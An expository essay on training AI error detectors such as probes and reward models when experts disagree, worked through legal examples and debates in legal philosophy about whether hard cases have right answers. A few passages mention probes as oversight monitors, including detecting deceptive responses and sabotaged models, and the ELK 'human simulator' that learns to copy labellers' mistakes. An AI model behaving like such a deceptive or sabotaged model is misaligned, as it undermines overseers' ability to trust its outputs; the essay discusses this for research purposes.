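# Training detectors of errors where experts disagree about what is correct

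## What an error detector learns from, and why expert disagreement matters

An error detector is a machine-learning model used to judge whether a piece of work, such as an answer, an argument or a document, is correct. AI developers want such detectors because language models produce more text than people have time to check. To train one, developers collect examples and attach a verdict to each. Anyone can confirm the verdicts in arithmetic, but in law, medicine, policy and much of research, the people qualified to give them often disagree. A detector trained on their verdicts may learn to predict something other than correctness.

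To build a detector that flags wrong statements of law in legal memos, a developer might hire several lawyers to mark thousands of sentences from memos as "error" or "no error". The detector trains on those marks and then looks for errors in memos that no lawyer has checked.

Researchers already test language models on related tasks. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, introduced errors into real legal citations by swapping in a different case or by keeping the right case and changing only the page number. Fourteen model configurations caught 93–100% of the wrong cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in legal briefs. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) reports high overall accuracy at checking claims against judicial opinions, but some serious errors in which a model confidently finds support where there is none. In both studies the researchers planted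 the errors, so they knew which items were wrong. They would have no such record for a sentence about what the law is, so its label (the verdict attached to a training item) is one lawyer's opinion or a mixture of several.

Expert opinions vary a good deal. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors each marked the same set of essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On 15 scripts from a German practice exam, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Experts also disagree on narrower questions. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether a court had implicitly applied a given legal article.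 They agreed on 66.6% of the items, compared with about half expected by chance.

### Probes and reward models

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's internal state. The language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the basic method, which is to choose a layer, record the vector for each input, and train a linear classifier to predict some property of the input from that vector.

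The usual classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector, w the weights and b the constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. In the memo task, p is the estimated probability that a sentence is labeled "error", which can differ from the probability that it is an error.

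In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag fabricated names, dates and citations while a model is writing, including in long legal text. On the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, a linear probe scored a fabricated item higher than a genuine one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The labels came from a second language model that searched the web for each item, and a human annotator who rechecked 50 of them agreed with 84%. The researchers counted items as fabricated when the search found too little evidence either way. A label can therefore be wrong even when there is a plain fact about whether the item is real, and training on such labels rewards a probe for flagging a genuine but obscure citation just as it does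 for flagging an invented one.

Probes are attractive for overseeing AI systems because they use the activations the monitored model already computes, so only the probe itself takes extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed the monitors Google now runs on its Gemini models. The best probes performed about as well as a full language model doing the same job, with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model lowered the error rate further, though the error bars are wide. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* lists other uses, including detecting deceptive responses and predicting when a deliberately sabotaged model is about to misbehave.

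A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number that scores how good the response is. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the standard process in four steps. Annotators rank possible outputs by some criterion. The designers combine the rankings if several people judged the same output. They train the reward model on the result, then use its scores to adjust a language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. In the memo task, lawyers could give a verdict on each paragraph separately, or compare two versions of a paragraph and pick the one that states the law more accurately.

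Comparisons are the more common choice. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that annotators prefer response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the two scores and σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 3 and 1 predict the same 88% preference for A as scores of 103 and 101. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that the score is a learned signal of preference and need not be a calibrated probability that the answer is correct. For example, a reward model can rank two paragraphs correctly even when both misstate the law.

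Developers train language models against these scores, so a fault in the reward model can spread into everything the trained system writes. Probes can also supply the training signal. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used their outputs this way to reduce fabrications. The two kinds of detector therefore differ more in their inputs and how they learn than in how people use them.

### Truth, consensus and habit

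Training adjusts the detector's weights to reduce the difference between its outputs and the labels. The law itself is not part of this calculation, so if a lawyer mislabels a sentence, training moves the detector towards the mistake as strongly as it would have moved it towards the right answer.

A detector that matches its labels well could therefore be tracking the ground truth, the consensus, or annotator idiosyncrasy. The ground truth is what actually makes a label right or wrong, regardless of what anyone says about it, though philosophers of law dispute whether every hard question has one. The consensus is the verdict that most qualified experts would give. Annotator idiosyncrasy is a habit or standard of one annotator or small team that other qualified people do not share. A "gold label" is the single label that a dataset treats as correct for an item, however the builder arrived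 at it, so the term does not specify which of the three the label reflects. Coyne, for example, describes gold labels that a system's designers supply themselves.

Suppose a 2025 memo contains the sentence "A party may ask a federal court to set aside a void judgment at any time." A judgment can be void because the court never had authority over the defendant. The federal rule requires a party to make such a request "within a reasonable time".

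Most experts in 2025 would probably have accepted the sentence as correct. The law firm Thompson Coburn, in *Supreme Court Clarifies Time Limits for Challenging “Void” Judgments Under Rule 60(b)(4)* (2026), counts eleven federal appeals courts that had held that the time limit does not apply to void judgments, and one that had applied it. A leading treatise agreed with the majority, whose reasoning was that a void judgment is a legal nullity and time cannot make it enforceable.

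In January 2026, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view in *Coney Island Auto Parts Unlimited, Inc. v. Burton* (2026). The company had waited about six years after the judgment to challenge it. The Court held that the limit covers every motion under the rule, because the text makes no exception for void judgments. If the rule meant the same thing in 2025, the memo's sentence was already wrong when its author wrote it.

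Now suppose the builder's annotators all come from one New York practice. Blansky (2026), who collected the disputed judgment for the winning side, writes in *Challenging Void Judgments After Coney Island* that the federal appeals court covering New York had been lenient towards such motions but had still refused some of them when the party had knowingly delayed for two or five years. Lawyers used to those decisions might well mark any unqualified "at any time" as "needs qualification". The same sentence would then be wrong by the ground truth, correct by the consensus of the day, and in need of qualification by the habits of the team. If the labelling form offers only "error" and "no error", the New York annotators have to choose a label that matches one of the other two verdicts, and the builder can no longer tell from this sentence alone which standard the detector has learned.

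The consensus in this example is less clear than eleven to one. The Supreme Court's footnote cites seven appeals courts on the majority side. Blansky describes more than one court as having applied the time limit before the ruling, and adds that courts that repeated the phrase "at any time" often turned away people who had known of a judgment for years. Counting the experts on each side therefore requires first deciding what counts as an expert's view.

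Most sentences in a memo state settled law, and the three verdicts agree on those. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls it "perfect aliasing" when two candidate labels agree on every training example. The labels then cannot show which of the two a probe has learned. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had made a similar point with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One component of the system answers people's questions about whether the diamond is safe. It might be a "direct translator", which reports what the system's internal model of the world contains, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the security camera would answer. On easy cases the two give identical answers and so have identical training error. Where the human labellers make a mistake, the simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistake. By the same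 logic, a memo detector trained in 2025 on consensus labels would have been penalized for applying the rule as the Supreme Court later interpreted it.

Experiments on real detectors give this worry some support. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and found that at sufficient scale the probes carried over well to true and false statements on other subjects. They deliberately chose uncontroversial statements, and acknowledged that they therefore could not distinguish truth from related features such as "commonly believed". *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' scores correlated with the writing styles of particular language model families, which suggests that some reward models favour a familiar style over quality.

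### Why this differs from ordinary label noise

Much of the large machine learning literature on wrong labels, or label noise, treats the mistakes as random scatter around a correct answer. That is reasonable for arithmetic. If an annotator marks "17 × 24 = 408" as an error, anyone can do the multiplication and correct the label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts labels in mathematical datasets with preference labels, which are judgments people make under particular instructions and time pressure. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and one may favor a wrong answer because it sounds confident. In the memo task, the usual way to check a lawyer's verdict is to ask another lawyer.

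Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to see what more checking can and cannot repair. They treat labelling as a measurement and break each observed label into parts:

observed label = true label + item difficulty + annotator tendency + passing slip

A passing slip comes from tiredness or distraction, and asking the same lawyer again will often expose it. An annotator's tendency is stable, so asking again does not help, but adding lawyers with different leanings dilutes it. Errors caused by item difficulty are harder to correct, because a difficult item can push everyone in the same direction. In an illustration from Chew and colleagues, two annotators label the false claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. Both choose "unverifiable" on the first attempt and again on the second. Averaging their labels would make the mistake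 look reliable without correcting it.

The sentence about void judgments has the same structure, since so many courts relied on the same maxim. Large panels do give stable verdicts. In the law professors' study that Nagl describes, averaging all 17 grades raised reliability from 0.58 to 0.96. But reliability measures whether a similar panel would give the same result again, and a similar panel in 2025 would probably have approved "at any time" again. Even unanimous labels can turn out to be wrong. In his dissent in *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), Alito complained that the Supreme Court had overturned a reading of a federal gun law adopted by every appeals court to consider the question. Lawyers labelling a statement of that reading in 2018 would have had little reason to disagree, so a builder who rechecked only the disputed items would have missed it.

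Some disagreement involves no mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites findings that more than 30% of the examples in two widely used preference datasets contain disagreement, and that pure annotation error, such as carelessness or misread instructions, explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. Under German examination law, as Nagl explains, an examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons, although a weakly argued solution may still earn fewer points. By that standard, a lawyer who labels such a solution an "error" because another answer seems better has mislabelled it. Averaging experts' verdicts can therefore erase legitimate disagreement, as well as preserve errors that all the experts share.

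Someone building an error detector makes a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. The builder first decides whether the disputed questions have right answers, and then what an "error" label should mean. The next steps are to choose annotators, write their instructions, find out why their verdicts differ, and combine those verdicts into training labels. The builder then trains a reward model, a probe or both. Before relying on the detector, the builder needs to test whether it tracks truth, consensus or its annotators' habits, and decide what happens when it flags a sentence.

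## Whether a disputed question has a right answer: the debate in legal philosophy

The memo's sentence about void judgments was wrong in 2025 only if the federal rule already meant what the Supreme Court said it meant in 2026. Some legal philosophers hold that the rule must have had a correct reading all along, whether or not anyone knew it. Others hold that some legal questions have no correct answer until a court gives one. On that view, there may have been no correct label for a lawyer to give the sentence before the ruling.

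The Supreme Court divided over the same issue in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about whether judges should defer to a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Justice Kagan, dissenting, argued that a statute can be ambiguous because Congress's instructions have run out, leaving more a question of policy than of law. The majority answered that every statute has a "single, best meaning". In *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, Capps (2025) tentatively defends the majority's position but acknowledges that most legal scholars reject it.

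### Hart: a settled core and an open fringe

Much of the modern debate starts from *The Concept of Law* (1961) by H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford philosopher. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles. It is less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, which has some features of the plain cases and lacks others. Hart thought every general rule has a core of settled meaning and an uncertain fringe, a feature he called "open texture".

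More careful drafting would not remove the fringe. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided how to treat a combination until they have faced it. The lawmakers who banned cars from the park decided that quiet there mattered more than driving. They never weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of toy cars, so their intentions contain no answer about toy cars. Courts have general principles for interpreting statutes, but those principles also use general words, so they have fringes of their own.

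According to Hart, a judge has discretion in the fringe. The judge asks whether the toy car resembles the plain cases closely enough in the respects that matter, and can defend the answer with good reasons, but is still making a choice. Some standards leave a lot of room for choice. If the law requires a company to charge a "fair rate", some rates will be plainly extortionate and others plainly too low to keep the business running. Hart denied that any single rate in between is the correct one. But he did not think most law was like this, since people apply most rules to their own conduct without having to ask an official.

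Hart also argued against "rule-sceptics", who held that the law is simply whatever the courts say it is. He imagines a game that people first play without an official scorer. The players apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. Then they appoint a scorer whose rulings nobody can challenge. Only the scorer's ruling now counts towards the result, but the scoring rule is the same as before and the scorer's job is to apply it. A scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the ruling is final.

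Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game the scorer cannot be mistaken, and a player who announces the score can only be predicting what the scorer will say. Hart thought real courts resemble the ordinary scorer, because judges treat rules as standards they ought to follow and criticize each other for departing from them. The argument succeeds against the claim that courts can never be wrong, but it applies only where a rule has settled content, since even an ordinary scorer has to choose in the fringe.

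The dispute over void judgments is hard to place in this scheme. The Supreme Court relied on the rule's text, and so treated the point as part of the core. Yet Hart described plain cases as those where people generally agree on how to apply the words, and most federal appeals courts had for years agreed on the opposite result. Hart could answer that those courts were agreeing about a maxim and had paid too little attention to the words of the rule. But if general agreement defines the core, ground truth there cannot differ much from consensus, and it is hard to explain how nearly everyone could be wrong about a plain case.

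Hart's description of what judges do in the fringe attracted the most criticism. *The Concept of Law* refers to the courts' "creative" and "rule-producing" functions. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that Hart still emphasized the law's indeterminacy in a postscript published in 1994. His best-known critic was Ronald Dworkin, who succeeded him at Oxford.

### Dworkin and the Sunday contract

Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagines a statute that reads "sacrilegious contracts shall henceforth be invalid". Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday. Tom sues to enforce it, and Tim replies that the statute makes it void. The public is divided on whether signing on a Sunday makes a contract sacrilegious. Very few of the legislators considered the question when they voted, and the legislators are now evenly divided on it. Dworkin asks whether there is a right answer for the judge to find.

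Lawyers usually talk as though a disputed legal question has a right answer. They treat a contract as either valid or not valid, and a defendant as either liable or not liable. If the contract is valid, the judge has at least a presumptive duty to enforce it, and if it is not valid, at least a presumptive duty to refuse. Dworkin calls the assumption behind this way of talking the bivalence thesis. It holds that, for concepts like validity and liability, either the claim or its opposite must be true, even when people disagree about which. He compares such disputes to the question of whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, which has a true answer even though historians are unsure what it is.

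Let p stand for "Tom's contract is valid" and ¬p for its logical negation, which is true exactly when p is false. According to the bivalence thesis, "Tom's contract is not valid" means ¬p, and either p or ¬p is true. Dworkin distinguishes two ways to reject this thesis.

One way to argue that a disputed legal question has no right answer is to claim that there is a third category between "valid" and "invalid". Tom may be neither young nor old but middle-aged, and his contract may similarly be neither valid nor invalid. Dworkin imagines a legal system in which contracts between adults are valid, contracts with young children are invalid, and contracts with people in their late teens are "inchoate", which means that the judge may choose whether to enforce them. An inchoate contract is neither valid nor invalid, so "invalid" does not mean "not valid" in that system.

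The other way to deny that a disputed question has a right answer is to claim that there is a gap in the truth values. On this view there is no third category, and "not valid" is the negation of "valid", but sometimes neither statement is true. Dworkin compares this to the case of a man on the border of middle age. It may be a mistake to say that he is middle-aged and also a mistake to say that he is not. The difference affects what a judge may do, because the law grants the judge a choice if there is a third category but provides nothing, not even permission to choose, if there is a gap.

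Dworkin's case against the third category relies on how lawyers speak. They treat "not valid" as the negation of "valid" and have no word, such as "inchoate", for a contract that is neither. He adds that concepts like validity exist partly to rule out a middle ground. In tennis, the players and the umpire need every serve to be "in" or "out", because the umpire has to call a fault or let play go on. Dworkin describes this evidence as powerful but not conclusive, which seems fair. The law does recognize "voidable" contracts, but these give one party a right to cancel, not the judge a free choice. The argument works less well outside concepts like validity, liability and guilt. Dworkin accepts that a judge may have a real choice over whether to adjourn a hearing early, or what sentence to set when the statute allows three to five years.

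### Vagueness, positivism and controversy

The possibility of a gap takes Dworkin longer to deal with, and he answers three arguments for it.

Dworkin argues that a vague statute can still give a definite legal answer, because its effect on the law depends on more than the meaning of its words. Many lawyers believe instead that vague words leave legal questions open, so if "sacrilegious" has no precise boundary, Tom's contract may have no definite status. But courts might follow a rule that a vague statute changes the existing law only as far as the undisputed meaning of its words requires. Under that rule, if Sunday contracts fall outside the undisputed meaning of "sacrilegious", Tom's contract is valid. Dworkin does not recommend this rule and uses it only to show that a definite answer is possible.

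Hart had already given a reason to doubt that rules of interpretation solve the problem of vagueness. These rules are vague too, and a judge may be unsure whether a Sunday contract lies within the undisputed meaning of "sacrilegious". Dworkin has a technical reply. If every statement is true, false, or neither, then "it is true that this contract is sacrilegious" is always either true or false, so the gap cannot reappear one level up. He concedes that a judge could still be uncertain in practice, but says this doesn't prove there is no answer. He also concedes that courts disagree about which rules of interpretation to use. His argument therefore shows that vagueness alone does not create gaps, but it leaves open whether legal practice contains enough shared rules to prevent them.

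Legal positivism, the view that law exists only because of human acts such as passing statutes or following customs, suggests another way a legal question could lack a right answer. If nobody has done anything to make Sunday contracts valid or to make them invalid, perhaps they are neither. For a legal proposition p, write L(p) for the fact that lawmakers have acted in a way that makes p true. Dworkin points out that positivists usually say that p is true exactly when L(p) holds. But then p is false whenever L(p) does not hold, so the question has a right answer. To avoid this conclusion, the positivist must say that L(p) makes p true but that the absence of L(p) does not make p false.

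Dworkin shows how that could happen by describing a game in which Dickens scholars discuss David Copperfield as though he were a real person. Under strict rules, they may call a statement about David true if Dickens wrote or implied it, and false if he denied it or implied its denial. Everything else is neither. Under looser rules, they may also call a statement true if it explains what Dickens did write better than its negation does. The claim that David had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth is neither true nor false under the strict rules, but may be one or the other under the looser rules, even though the novel is the same.

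Dworkin concludes that the number of gaps in the law depends on which game a country's lawyers are playing. This is probably the most useful idea in the article, because it replaces a puzzle about the nature of law with a question about what lawyers accept as a reason. It also leaves his position open to an objection, because if lawyers disagree about the rules of the game, with some playing strictly and others loosely, their practice may not settle whether a question has an answer.

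The last argument, which Dworkin considers the most influential, bears most directly on disputed labels. According to this argument, a legal claim cannot be true if reasonable lawyers would still disagree about it after learning all the relevant "hard facts", meaning physical facts and facts about what people did and thought. Dworkin replies that this assumes only hard facts can make a legal claim true. The Dickens scholars do not make that assumption when they argue about which account of David makes better sense of the book, and they can usually tell a strong argument from a weak one even when they disagree about the conclusion.

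Dworkin then imagines a machine that predicts every scholar's opinions about David Copperfield from that scholar's blood chemistry. Such a machine might show that literary interpretation differs from astronomy, but Dworkin argues that the scholars would still have the reasons that their training taught them to recognize. By the same argument, a model that predicted each lawyer's verdict from that lawyer's background would not prove that the lawyers' disputes have no right answer. But people who share a training can recognize the same reasons, rank the same arguments and feel that they are making progress even if no fact settles their hardest disagreements. Dworkin shows that a controversial question can have a right answer, but he still needs a separate argument that it does.

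### Fit, justification and ties

Dworkin's positive account works like the looser Dickens game. A legal claim is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it more strongly than it supports the opposite claim. Lawyers judge a theory offered as a justification on two dimensions, fit and political morality. One theory fits better than another if, roughly, a person who held it would have enacted more of the existing law. If two theories fit equally well, the better one in political morality is the one that comes closer to capturing the rights people really have.

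One lawyer might defend the sacrilege statute by arguing that the state should protect a day of worship, and another by arguing, more narrowly, that the state should not enforce promises that mock religion. If the law lets shops open on Sundays and courts routinely enforce Sunday sales, the narrower theory fits better, because a legislator who cared about protecting the day would not have made those rules. Under that theory, Tom's contract is valid. If the rest of the law did not deal with Sundays, the two theories might fit equally well, and a judge would have to ask which is morally better.

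Ties are possible in this scheme. If nothing in the novel makes one blood type more likely than another, the scholars should refuse to say either that David had type A or that he did not. But Dworkin thinks that such cases will be so rare in a modern legal system "as to be exotic". A theory has to fit a great deal of settled law, so two theories are unlikely to fit it equally well, and if they do, the moral dimension is available to separate them. He adds that nobody will find undisputed examples of ties by searching the law reports, since judges argue in every opinion that one side has the better case.

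Dworkin's claim that ties are rare can be challenged on several grounds. Fit is hard to measure, because lawyers can disagree about how much weight a precedent deserves. The moral dimension depends on there being moral truths. Dworkin accepts that a moral sceptic will think this dimension adds nothing, and that some moral considerations might be impossible to rank. He says only that nobody has yet argued this successfully, and that he has not shown that it can't be done. In a later reply, Hart agreed that judges in hard cases look for principles behind the existing law, but observed that they often find several that support different outcomes, with nothing in the law to rank them. The rarity of ties therefore remains a conjecture, though it would be more secure if lawyers shared a moral theory.

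### Realists, critical legal studies and the easy cases

The American legal realists, a loose movement of the 1920s and 1930s, had come to doubt that disputed cases have right answers by looking at how courts decide them. Felix Cohen argued in 1931 that every judicial decision is a choice between rules that all fit the past cases but require opposite results in the present one. Karl Llewellyn later listed accepted principles for interpreting statutes in opposing pairs. In a recent argument in this tradition, *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, Pi uses two theorems to argue that neither past examples nor written language can fix what a legal rule requires. Pi concludes that any regularity in judges' decisions must have causes outside the law, such as social conditioning or economic pressure.

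Scholars in the critical legal studies movement, which flourished in American law schools in the 1970s and 1980s, turned similar observations into a political critique. Yablon, in *The Indeterminacy of the Law*, describes them as rejecting the idea that legal doctrine can ever compel a particular result. One of their methods was to find a counter-rule for each rule, as in Duncan Kennedy's example from contract law. If a customer promises to pay a builder more for work the builder already owes, the promise is unenforceable because the customer gets nothing new in return. But a judge who wants to enforce it can find that the parties silently cancelled the old contract and made a new one.

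In the best-known reply, *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, Solum (1987) argues that if every case could go either way, there would be no easy cases, and there are obviously many. For example, the first paragraph of his article does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal, and eating ice cream at home breaks no law. A sceptic could always invent extra facts that would make eating the ice cream illegal, but needing to invent them shows that the law has an answer to the case as described.

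Some sceptics fall back on a general claim about language, that any rule has a deviant interpretation that fits all its past uses. A traffic law that requires motor vehicles to stop at red lights, for example, might not cover blue Mercedes cars on Tuesdays. Solum accepts that this is logically possible but denies that it matters in practice, because no driver or judge would act on it. His reply also limits what Pi's theorems can show. They may prove that words and examples do not logically exclude strange readings, but lawyers share enough habits of reading to exclude most of them in practice. On this view, an easy case is easy partly because lawyers agree about it, as it was for Hart.

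Joseph Singer, another critical scholar, offered a subtler defence. He argued that judges' decisions may be quite predictable even if the rules they cite do not determine the result, because judges share customs, institutions and political outlooks. Solum replies that judges report being constrained by doctrine, and that the simplest explanation is that they read the rules and try to follow them. This seems right for easy cases, such as those about ice cream and traffic lights, but Singer's suggestion is harder to dismiss in closer ones. Anyone training a detector faces a related risk, because a model could predict lawyers' verdicts very accurately by learning what lawyers have in common, even in an area where the law does not settle the answer.

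Between the extremes, Solum distinguishes three situations. The law is determinate if a judge could square exactly one result of a lawsuit with the legal materials, indeterminate if a judge could square every imaginable result with them, and underdeterminate if a judge could square more than one but not all. A court that hears Tom's case could imaginably enforce the contract, refuse to enforce it, or send Tim to prison for signing it. The law excludes the third result, so if it leaves the first two open, it is underdeterminate.

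Solum argues that critical scholars often prove underdeterminacy and then claim to have proved indeterminacy. Girardeau Spann, for example, suggested that the constitutional requirement that a president be at least 35 might stand for a principle of maturity, so that a precocious 34-year-old could qualify. Even on that reading, the rule would still exclude an immature eleven-year-old. In the Federalist Society's short video *How Determinate Is the Constitutional Text?*, Solum applies a similar view to the US Constitution and considers most of its text determinate.

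Ken Kress reached a related conclusion in *Legal Indeterminacy* (1989), arguing that the critics had established at most a moderate amount of indeterminacy. In later work he also separated whether the law contains a right answer from whether anyone can know it, two questions that people on both sides had tended to confuse. Kress and Solum have the stronger argument about law as a whole. But it gives annotators limited help with a disputed item, because lawyers seldom dispute the easy cases. Such an item may lack a right answer even if most legal questions have one.

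### Leiter, Capps and the coin-flipping judges

Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law at the University of Chicago, states the realist position more carefully. He holds that the law is indeterminate when the available legal reasons don't justify exactly one outcome. This happens mainly because lawyers accept several legitimate but conflicting ways of reading statutes and precedents. He confines the claim largely to cases that reach appeals courts, since people tend not to spend money appealing a question with an obvious answer, so Solum's ice cream example doesn't count against it.

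Leiter also responds to an argument from Dworkin's later work. Judges sometimes agree on what a statute says and what earlier courts decided, yet disagree about what makes a legal claim true, for example whether a statute's purpose can override its text. Dworkin called this theoretical disagreement. If law rests on conventions among officials, as Hart believed, there should be no law where officials share no convention. Yet the judges argue as though there is a right answer. In *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement* (2009), Leiter replies that these judges are either insincere, perhaps without realizing it, or mistaken about the state of the law. He adds that such disputes are a tiny fraction of all legal questions, and that Hart's theory explains the widespread agreement on the rest well.

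Judges write as though the law settles every case. Capps thinks that insincerity and confusion should be explanations of last resort, and he offers the simpler explanation that the law does settle all cases, or very nearly all. His most original evidence comes from judges who were disciplined for deciding close questions by tossing a coin. If the law had not settled those cases, it is hard to see what legal duty the judges broke.

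Capps considers several replies. Joseph Raz, a student of Hart's, suggested that when the law does not settle a case, a judge must choose the morally best outcome. Capps answers that a professional duty to do so is itself a legal duty. If that duty determines an outcome, so does the law, and if it does not, it still fails to explain why a judge may not flip a coin. Timothy Endicott suggested that judges need a strict habit of never giving up the search for an answer, and Capps gives much the same response.

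The dilemma overlooks the possibility that a legal duty can govern how a judge decides without fixing the result. For example, an employer might tell a hiring panel to read every application and choose the candidate they honestly judge to be best. A panel that tossed a coin would break this rule, but two panels could both follow it and choose different people. Capps himself cites the view that judicial duties include duties about how to deliberate. He would probably respond that if the relevant considerations favour neither side, any choice is arbitrary, and if they favour one side, there is a right answer. That response assumes that there is a single correct way to weigh the considerations, which Hart and Leiter deny.

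The evidence from judicial opinions is similarly mixed. Opinions almost always present the result as legally required. But respected judges, including Oliver Wendell Holmes and Benjamin Cardozo, said in more reflective moments that judges have to make law in some cases. Capps is right to ask those who deny that there are right answers to explain their reasoning, and he describes his own conclusion as tentative. The coin cases show that judges must take disputed questions seriously, but they don't show that those questions have right answers.

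### Patterson: truth as accepted argument

In *Law and Truth* (1996), Dennis Patterson argues that lawyers show a legal claim to be true by using forms of argument that their profession accepts, and that nothing behind those arguments makes it true. Most of the other writers assume that something does, such as a lawmaker's act or the best moral justification of existing law. Patterson takes his list of forms from Philip Bobbitt's work on constitutional law: arguments from text, history, precedent, the structure of government, the country's ethos, and practical consequences.

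This describes everyday legal work well, and it does not equate truth with majority opinion. A lawyer in 2025 could have made an ordinary textual argument that most of the appeals courts were wrong about void judgments. The Supreme Court accepted that argument a few months later.

The difficulty comes when accepted forms of argument conflict, as text and a long line of precedent did in the void-judgment dispute. Patterson prefers the reading that least disturbs the rest of what lawyers accept. This resembles Dworkin's test of fit without the moral dimension, and it has the same problem, because lawyers who give text more weight than precedent will disagree with those who do the opposite about which reading disturbs less. If nothing settles how much weight each form deserves, the account seems to permit more than one answer, each correct by the standards of a different school.

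### What each view implies for a label

If Dworkin or Capps is right, a disputed item nearly always has one true value, which the annotators may not know. When lawyers disagree about Tom's contract, their disagreement then reflects uncertainty about a fact, and some of them are mistaken. A later court ruling is good evidence of the true value, but it can be wrong too. Capps points out that a rule telling someone to guess a number picked by a random generator has a correct answer but gives no guidance towards it. He therefore claims that a competent judge can always make at least a slightly educated guess about what the law requires. If judges could not do this, a true value would still exist, but expert labels would not help a detector find it.

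Where the law deliberately grants a choice, the item needs a third label, "permitted". If a statute allows a sentence of three to five years, a memo that says the judge must impose five is wrong, but neither "must impose four" nor "must not impose four" would be right. Annotators cannot always recognize these items from the wording. A federal rule says that an appeals court "may" correct certain plain errors that a criminal defendant failed to raise in time. As Capps explains, the Supreme Court has held that courts must correct such an error if it seriously affects the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the proceedings, and must not do so otherwise.

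On Hart's view, a case in the fringe should be left unlabelled until someone with authority decides it. *Determining Rights* makes a comparable point about the US Bill of Rights. The text protects "the freedom of speech" but says almost nothing about what that freedom includes, so someone has to specify what it requires in particular cases, and who should do so is a further question. On this view, the date of a label matters. A statement about the toy car could have no truth value on Monday and be false on Tuesday, after a court has ruled, and a lawyer who marked it "no error" on Monday would not have misread anything. Whether detector builders should use such rulings as labels is a separate question, especially since some disputes never reach a court.

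On the relativist reading of Patterson, a label is incomplete unless it includes a school of interpretation. "Error, if text takes priority over precedent" and "no error, if precedent takes priority over text" could both be accurate labels for the same sentence in the void-judgment memo. If a builder dropped the conditions, the two lawyers' labels would seem to contradict each other, even though each lawyer had correctly applied a different standard.

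Even so, some statements about an open question are wrong under all of these views. If the law leaves a judge free to enforce Tom's contract or not, a memo is wrong if it says that signing the contract can lead to prison, or that the law dictates the judge's decision.

To find out which view applies to a given item, a builder has to look at the lawyers' reasons and the legal materials behind them, not just count verdicts. Ten lawyers could split five to five over the Sunday contract because the answer is hard to find, because the law lets the judge choose, because no court has decided yet, or because half of them put the text first. The view that applies may also differ from one item to the next. Even Dworkin, who thought that Tom's contract very probably had a right answer, accepted that the choice of a sentence between three and five years might not have one.

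## Deciding what a label stands for

A builder who believes a disputed question has a right answer still has to decide whether the labels should aim at that answer. The lawyers who label the memos could instead apply their firm's policy or report what most of the profession thinks. All three options are reasonable, but they require different lawyers and instructions, and sometimes produce different labels for the same sentence.

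### Three roles for annotators

Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators can play. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to examine. They can give evidence about some fact. Or they can exercise authority, meaning their decision gives the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, even if the designers think the decision is mistaken.

When annotators extend the designers' judgment, the designers should pick people who are likely to answer as they would. They should also word questions around their own standard, as in "Which best fits company policy?" They can overrule annotators freely, since they want to reproduce their own judgment. They can test annotators against answers they wrote themselves, and agreement between annotators is also a fair check, because everyone is trying to reproduce the same judgment. Disagreement counts as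 noise, so a single yes-or-no label is usually enough. OpenAI's InstructGPT project (2022), a major early effort to train language models on human preferences, largely took this approach. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators.

Annotators who give evidence about a subject should know something about it that the designers don't. The designers therefore look for experts and ask them a question like "Given what you know, is this true?" If an expert disagrees with the designers, they have a reason to change their minds. Agreement is again a fair check, and a majority verdict is defensible if each expert is right more often than wrong and their mistakes are independent. If lawyers learned a maxim from the same treatise, their mistakes about it are not independent.

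A label may also stand for what a community believes. The designers then need a representative sample of that community, or people who are good at judging its opinion, and might ask "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" Low agreement is no longer a sign of bad work, since a divided community should produce divided answers. The label should record the share of people on each side.

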